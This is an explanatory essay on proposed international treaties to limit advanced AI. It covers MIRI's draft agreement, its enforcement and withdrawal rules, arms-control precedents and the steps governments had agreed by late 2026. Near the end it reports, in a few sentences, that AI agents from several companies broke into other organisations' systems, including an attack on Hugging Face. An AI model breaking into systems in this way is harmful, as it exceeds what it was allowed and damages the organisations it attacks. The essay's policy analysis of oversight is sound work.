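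A state that openly refuses to join is certain to be detected, so *p* is 1 and a penalty just above 1, such as losing access to AI chips, is enough. A benefit of the same size for members only would work equally well. It should therefore be easier to persuade countries to join than to stop them from cheating afterwards.

Fear of a shared disaster also changes the choice. Suppose that if one or both states race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 30 points. Each state then expects to lose 3 points from this risk if either races, even if it holds back itself.

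| | B limits AI | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits AI** | 3, 3 | −3, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

Now each state does best by copying the other. If B limits AI, A gets 3 by doing the same and only 1 by racing. If B races, A does slightly better by racing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, A should limit AI if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. Inspections help here mainly by reassuring each side that the other is limiting AI, and penalties matter less.

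But with these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma disappears only if leaders believe the chance of disaster is above about 3%. A leader who shares Dean Ball's estimate of 0.01% would still prefer to race, and only penalties or rewards could change that.

### Three ways to begin

MIRI's proposed agreement would start with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect these two to bring in nearly every other country through their influence, along with security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, if necessary, economic sanctions. The two could also invite other powerful states to the Executive Council's discussions without giving them a vote.

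The authors also describe how the two countries could work up to the full agreement:

1. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each starts tracking its own AI chips, and research on verification begins.
2. They set up secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. Other countries can adopt the same reporting forms.
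3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to check chip use.
4. The agreement takes effect, and its members try to persuade the countries still outside.

After that, the world would work on making superintelligence safe, and build it only once the solutions were ready. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical path and don't recommend it over others. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treaty comes with a warning against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. The early steps would be useful even if the later ones never happened, since both governments would learn something about each other's AI without giving up much. However, the plan doesn't oblige them to move from one step to the next.

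The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* say that a group of willing states could also begin negotiations without waiting for the largest powers. Such a group could bind its own developers and set conditions for selling AI in its markets. Even if its members' own AI industries were small, it might have power over the supply of chips. The Netherlands is the only source of the most advanced chip-making machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. A coalition that included both countries could threaten to cut off supplies to outsiders. But both rely on the United States for their defence, so they would probably not use this threat against it.

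Near-universal membership through the UN would give a treaty the most legitimacy and leave developers the fewest countries where they could avoid its rules, but it would be slow to achieve. A General Assembly resolution can invite states to negotiate, but it cannot bind them to a treaty they have not joined. Waiting for everyone can also let a few countries block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is still not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it, and nine of them have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification.

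Which of these routes is suitable depends on the limit. A willing coalition could do a lot to protect children within its borders from manipulative AI, whatever other countries did, but it could not prevent superintelligence if the United States and China kept working to build it.

### What members would owe and receive

The three treaty drafts have quite different terms.

| | Miotti, 2023 | The book's treaty, 2025 | MIRI's agreement, November 2025 |
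|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 60 days after the second ratification | No condition in the closing articles | No condition in the closing articles |
| Duties on joining | Ban AI above the cap and report large concentrations of chips | Stop work that advances towards superintelligence, and move large chip clusters to monitored sites | The same |
| Who pays | Not stated | All members, on a scale based on UN dues | Members of the Executive Council |
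| Benefits | A promise to work on sharing the benefits of safe AI worldwide | The right to own AI chips under supervision | The same |
| Non-members | Not mentioned | No right to AI chips that could help build superintelligence | The same |
| Disputes | Negotiation or other peaceful means | The council decides by majority | The council decides by consensus |
| Notice to leave | 6 months, with reasons | 12 months, giving up large chip clusters | 12 months, giving up large chip clusters |

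Under Miotti's treaty, any two countries could bring the ban into force, even if neither had an AI industry. Joining early would be unattractive, because the first members would gain almost no safety while giving up every model above the cap, including those their businesses already used. Everyone else could keep those models. The draft has no penalties for violators. Members would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto any action.

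MIRI's agreement deals with free riders much more directly. A country that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from members, and members would need permission to sell it other advanced chips. The agreement also encourages members to help each other spy on AI projects in non-member countries. A country with no chip industry would lose a lot by staying out. China already has its own chip supply chain, which is one reason the agreement needs it as a member from the start.

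### After an accusation

Under Article XI of MIRI's agreement, a country that suspects another of breaking the rules first asks for an explanation. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for help or request a challenge inspection. The council can also have technical staff collect documents and hold closed meetings.

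If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It can also recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, such as cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres.

A country doesn't need the council's permission to take a Protective Action. It needs credible evidence that somebody, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules or is about to start. Exceeding the training limits without permission counts as such an attempt. However, several conditions restrict the use of force:

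- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, the country first tries measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- It may target only the AI project. It may not use the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- It publishes its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping, as soon as security allows.
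- It stops when the coalition certifies that the project has ended, when the owner has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when it decides for itself that the threat has passed.

Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a country that used more force than necessary.

### Whether permission to use force could start a war

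One objection to Article XII is that it could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. The attacking country judges its own evidence, and the review comes after the attack. Members have promised not to retaliate, but a government whose data centre has just been destroyed may well break that promise, and countries outside the agreement never made it.

The legal basis is also weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Most international lawyers do not accept that this right covers attacks on threats that are not yet imminent. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, so the parties to MIRI's treaty could not give themselves a right to bomb a country that had never joined.

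Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty says. They expect leaders to be willing to use limited force once they understand the threat, so they think it is better to say openly what would provoke an attack and to restrict such attacks. They consider this deterrent essential to the agreement. MIRI adds that the agreement should make war less likely because it gives governments inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly way to leave.

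This is a good answer if governments are already prepared to attack each other over AI, but if they are not, Article XII would give them a justification they now lack. According to the paper, similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. Omitting it here would weaken the deterrent somewhat, but would also remove a clause that many governments could not sign.

Iran is the main precedent cited for using force against violators, and it gives that argument mixed support. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. It accepted strict limits in 2015 through negotiation, after years of sanctions. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with international inspectors. Force can therefore end the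 inspections that an agreement depends on. An attack by the United States or China on the other would also be much more dangerous, because both have nuclear weapons and Iran had none.

### Enforcing the rules against a country with a veto

Most of Article XI would fail in a dispute between the United States and China. Because the council decides by consensus, the accused country could block a finding that it had broken the rules, any collective penalty, and a critical review of its own military action.

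The veto would block the moderate, collective responses, but each country could still impose its own sanctions or use force under Article XII.

Scher and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. In their notes, they say that the voting rules reflect which countries hold power, that both countries are needed, and that each would rely on its own intelligence gathering to monitor the other. Under the treaty in the book, neither country has a veto, and a majority of the 15-member council could rule against either one. Such a ruling would help other governments decide whether to impose sanctions, but it could not force a superpower to obey.

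Rivals have kept agreements without a court to rule on violations. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The main penalty for cheating was that the other side might withdraw, as the United States did in 2019 over Russian violations.

The prisoner's dilemma table helps explain why this can work. A state that cheats gains one point this year, but once its rival responds by racing, the cheater gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later year. The threat is weaker for superintelligence, because a leader who expects one successful violation to bring permanent dominance has no reason to care about losing the agreement afterwards.

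### Leaving the agreement

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Under Article XV, a country may withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a custodian that the council approves or make them permanently unusable. Other countries could still take Protective Actions against it after it left.

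In effect, a country that left the organisation would still be bound by the ban. Smaller countries might hesitate to commit permanently. The two largest, the United States and China, would be unlikely to honour the commitment, since the United States could need China's approval for where its chips went. A government that left to race ahead on AI would keep its chips.

Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and that leaving chips in place shortens the time a country would need to break out. If members dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they use now.

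The paper mentions some stronger options that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's data centres. New chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several countries, or members could put their data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These methods would also work against cheating, without any bombing. But a country that let a rival switch off its data centres would be open to blackmail, especially if its hospitals and banks depended on them.

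### What earlier treaties show

The organisers of the Global Call cite five earlier treaties, among others, as evidence that countries can agree on limits. These five treaties have very different rules for when they take effect and how countries can leave.

| Treaty | In force | Ratifications needed | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | 43, including the US, UK and USSR | 3 months |
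| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | 22, including the same three | 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 11, covering two-thirds of world consumption | 1 year, after four years of membership |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | 65 | 90 days |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | 40 | 6 months |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that countries will accept unequal duties if they get something in return. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, while the rest gave up the right to build them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. MIRI's agreement also gives a few countries more power, but it holds every country to the same training limits. That makes it fairer but much harder for the leading AI countries to accept, because they would have to give up what they deny to others, which the nuclear powers never had to do.

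North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It did so in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, which gave other governments more than three years to respond. They imposed sanctions but failed to stop the test. A country that had 10,000 H100s when it left an AI agreement could pass MIRI's proposed training ceiling in little more than a day, although one such run would not necessarily produce anything dangerous.

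The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Other members could complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as China and the United States would on MIRI's council. Large training runs are easier to detect than a weapons laboratory, but secret research is not, so this history is mainly a warning about MIRI's ban on research.

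**The Chemical Weapons Convention** is the best evidence that inspections and disarmament can work together. Its members restrict trade in the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which were destroyed under inspectors' oversight. But it kept others, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The penalty was mild: the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Most armies had lost interest in chemical weapons by the 1990s, whereas governments increasingly want powerful AI.

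The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best model for preventing free riding. Members had to stop buying those chemicals from non-members within about a year, and later had to stop selling to them. Richer countries supported a fund to pay for developing countries to switch to alternatives, and gave them an extra ten years. China and India joined soon after members agreed on the fund, and every UN member eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions made joining attractive once enough other countries had done so.

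MIRI's restrictions on chip sales could work in a similar way, and drafters could also copy the rule for entry into force. In a 2025 dataset by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputing capacity and China had 15%. A treaty that required members to hold two-thirds of the world's capacity could not take effect without the United States, and a 90% threshold would require both countries. Early members would then avoid giving up AI on their own, but either power could block the treaty from taking effect.

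Countries would have to give up more under an AI treaty than they did under the ozone treaty. Companies could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals at a reasonable cost, and countries didn't expect the chemicals to help them win a war. Members of the ozone treaty also had time to correct violations, which members of an AI treaty might not have. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned gas, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the authorities acted.

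The Mine Ban Treaty is the main precedent for going ahead with only the countries willing to join. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Clearing a minefield makes the people nearby safer even if other countries keep their mines. A superintelligence ban that only some countries joined would give its members much less protection, because a system built elsewhere could still harm them.

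Even the landmine coalition has suffered from the absence of the major powers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided they might need mines to defend themselves. All five had left the treaty by February 2026.

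## What governments have agreed to so far

By the end of November 2026, governments had set up a scientific panel and a yearly debate and had planned a US-Chinese hotline, but they had not agreed to limit what anyone may build. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an agreement by the end of 2026. The table compares the main demands with the closest thing governments have agreed to.

| What campaigners asked for | Closest agreement | Does it bind states? | Does anyone check? |
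|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines by the end of 2026 | Leaders' call for common standards and a possible oversight institution (September 2026) | No | No |
| A binding treaty on AI | Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights (2024) | Only states that ratify it, once it is in force | Parties report to each other |
| Humans decide on nuclear launches | Statement by the US and Chinese presidents (November 2024) | No | No |
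| No autonomous weapons without human control | Two more years of work on an "instrument" (November 2026) | Undecided | No |
| A ban on superintelligence | None | – | – |
| A cap on training compute | None | – | – |
| An international oversight body | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | The panel assesses the science but does not inspect anyone |
| Shared reporting of incidents | Planned US-China channel (September 2026) | No | No |
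| Outside safety checks on developers | White House accord and Paris call, both with companies | No | Outside auditors or evaluators, with no penalties announced |

### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to InfoCom, the *Global Call* campaign wants to build on existing binding frameworks, including this convention.

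The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the ten signatories on the first day, and Canada and Japan signed in 2025. Five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it takes effect. None had ratified it a year after it opened for signature.

The convention would do little to prevent the dangers that most treaty campaigners worry about. It leaves out national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts research and development before release, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore cover a test in which an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, but probably not a huge training run in a closed data centre. Each state can also choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies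 or pursue the same aims another way.

The treaty requires each party to consider whether to ban particular uses of AI, which is the closest it comes to a red line. Two parties could reach opposite conclusions about the same use without breaking the treaty.

### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define control. A president who has six minutes to accept or reject a machine's recommendation still makes the decision, but perhaps with less control than most people would want.

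The UN General Assembly later backed a non-binding resolution, led by Mexico, on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Techy44's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. More than 50 countries therefore declined to support it, even though this should be the easiest red line to agree on.

Governments were even more reluctant about military AI in general. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of more than 80 countries endorsed a set of non-binding principles, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*. The United States and China refused. Officials at the summit described a fear of falling behind rivals.

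Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further than those on any other prohibition the *Global Call* gives as an example. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, which is also the *Global Call*'s deadline.

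Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the consensus rule, any of the three could also block a treaty in 2028. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and those that want a treaty could leave the consensus forum and write their own. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, which had both advantages and drawbacks because it left out the major military powers.

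### From New York to New Delhi and Geneva

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, by consensus. The United States proposed it and China was among 123 co-sponsors, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UN adopts first global AI resolution* (2024). The non-binding resolution encouraged countries to protect human rights and personal data and to monitor AI for risks.

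The consensus had broken down by February 2026, when the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

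That same month, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, where the *Global Call*'s organisers had hoped states would endorse some first red lines. The summit produced the New Delhi Declaration, a voluntary text concerned mainly with spreading the benefits of AI. The summit series has no permanent staff and each host chooses the agenda, so one host can easily drop a subject that the previous one thought urgent. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) argues that these arrangements limit the series' long-term influence on policy.

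The organisers next hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, would produce a set of red lines with advice from the scientific panel. The dialogue was open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and campaigners.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva but made no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. Both had publicly supported the *Global Call*, so they had good reason to keep their advocacy separate from their work on the panel. The panel plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different forms of governance work. None is specifically about red lines, though the governance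 brief could examine them.

Governments' priorities are another obstacle. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computers and skills to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A government whose citizens have little access to AI may see a treaty that limits it as another way to be left behind. A campaign for red lines at the UN would probably have to offer such countries something in return, as the ozone treaty did.

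The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate ends with that session. The panel's members serve three-year terms.

### September at the UN

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement has three requests:

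- Companies should accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before they deploy a model.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The launch list names 22 people from 20 countries. Some campaigners counted 22 countries, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and another signatory was the president of the European Commission. The launch signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and others joined later. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the launch list.

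The third request is the closest any large group of leaders has come to what treaty campaigners want. An institution that convenes states when a model crosses a threshold would provide part of the trigger that many proposals lack. However, the leaders did not choose the thresholds, say what the states would do once they met, or ask for a slowdown or a pause. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying an interview with Politico, reported that Stubb would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN. He left this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN.

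Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre. The two leading AI powers, each of which can veto a Council resolution, disagreed. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported restrictions and close cooperation, while the US representative rejected global governance, according to the Russian news site CNews.

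### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States was more willing to talk to China directly. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

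By mid-November the channel was not yet working. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism for serious incidents in September, but senior officials still mainly contacted each other directly, according to Reuters reporting summarised by VOA (2026). Bessent said the two sides would use talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and share ways of testing advanced AI.

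Both governments would also need to learn about incidents at home before they could report them. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. The two governments could therefore share over a hotline only what companies had chosen to reveal or what officials had discovered themselves.

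Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but VOA reported that no written statement issued after the talks included this. Bessent gave more than one version of the agreement in the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and also that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. The second version would allow a general to order an offensive and leave AI to choose every target.

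China's official account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, but neither country could use them to accuse the other of a violation. That week in Geneva, the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons.

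### Promises made with companies

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and Lee and Hedlin note that it neither requires companies to report safety problems to regulators nor sets deadlines for reporting them. An auditor could find a serious fault without the government hearing about it. No other country is involved in the accord, so it does not reassure foreign rivals.

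The French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together on 9 November. Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a text on independent evaluation, incident reporting and ways to interrupt a model. Evaluators would look for loss of control as well as misuse, and a public directory would list non-sensitive results. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The directory could still be useful because outsiders would see which companies had published nothing.

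### The end-of-2026 deadline

A month before the *Global Call*'s deadline, governments had not agreed to the operational red lines with strong enforcement that it demands. They had also not adopted the organisers' milder alternative, a UN resolution or ministerial statement that would allow treaty negotiations to begin.

The leaders' call of September came closest, but it contains no prohibitions and only invites states to explore the idea of an institution. Mexico's resolution concerns one of the campaign's examples, so it could arguably count, but it covers none of the others and has no enforcement.

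Another UN resolution, drafted by Russia, was still due for a final vote in December. A General Assembly committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and 72news reported that China, India and Brazil were in favour. Its title refers to supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The text opposes letting a few companies and countries monopolise AI, but it does not cover military uses and would not create any red lines. CNews, citing a Russian diplomat, reported that Western countries objected mainly to its provisions on sharing technology and promoting development.

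Guterres asked on 23 November for a framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, "within the next year" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He evidently no longer expected one in 2026.

### Legislators who want a ban

In the United States, the main bill is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. According to their summary, it would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop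 others from building it.

The bill goes further than the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its ban is permanent, with no exception if scientists later agree that superintelligence is safe. It also sets a much lower threshold, covering AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify. A court would have to decide which humans to compare them with and how broad the range must be.

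The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, also called in November for a ban and an urgent pause in advanced AI development. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, a milder demand than the American bill's.

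### What the campaigns may have caused

Several of these steps began too early for the recent campaigns to have caused them. Governments started negotiating the Council of Europe convention in 2022. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement ten months before the *Global Call*, whose organisers cite the statement as a precedent. The UN agreed to create its panel and Dialogue in 2024. The talks on autonomous weapons are older still and have their own long-standing campaign. The Beijing scientists did meet Chinese officials eight months before the nuclear statement, but the scientists' five red lines did not include nuclear command.

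The steps governments took in autumn 2026 came after the campaigns, but also after AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' systems. The leaders' call mentions those breaches first, then the warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Campaigners had been asking for tests, thresholds and an international body since 2023, and 20 countries endorsed all three about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The breaches probably moved the leaders to act. The campaigns may have influenced what the leaders asked for, though companies' own safety policies had also made capability thresholds familiar.

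The campaigns' influence is clearest in the Sanders bill. One of its definitions, which covers AI that can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", closely resembles the definition in MIRI's draft agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, much as others had endorsed open letters. The *Statement on Superintelligence* had made a ban a familiar demand nearly a year earlier. The bill's drafters clearly used ideas the movement had developed, though this doesn't prove that a particular campaign persuaded Sanders.

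The campaigns have a weaker claim to credit for the US-China channel, because both governments have their own interest in preventing an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack, and the Trump administration rejects most of what the campaigners want.

### Steps towards limits, or a substitute for them

Optimists would say that governments are building the parts of a later treaty. Shared incident reports would show which dangers are real. If American and Chinese experts used the same tests, they might eventually agree on whether a model had crossed a line. Optimists can point to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. However, the two countries had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, so the hotline was at most a sign that relations had improved.

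The US government has tried to rule out this kind of progress. Michael Kratsios of the White House said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Governments are also dividing into groups. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, promoted by China. Tanner and colleagues describe China's plan as an attempt to build an alternative set of institutions. Rival bodies could each write standards, but a limit on both American and Chinese laboratories needs rules that both countries accept.

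A more pessimistic interpretation is that small steps let governments appear to act while avoiding real limits. This is most convincing for autonomous weapons, where most countries wanted to negotiate but accepted a weaker mandate to keep the objectors involved. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because neither the United States nor China had offered to accept a ban or a compute cap that the hotline could have replaced.

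None of the steps agreed so far would help an inspector find a hidden data centre or check a training run. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be the first step to produce something usable in a treaty, if the two governments carry it out.
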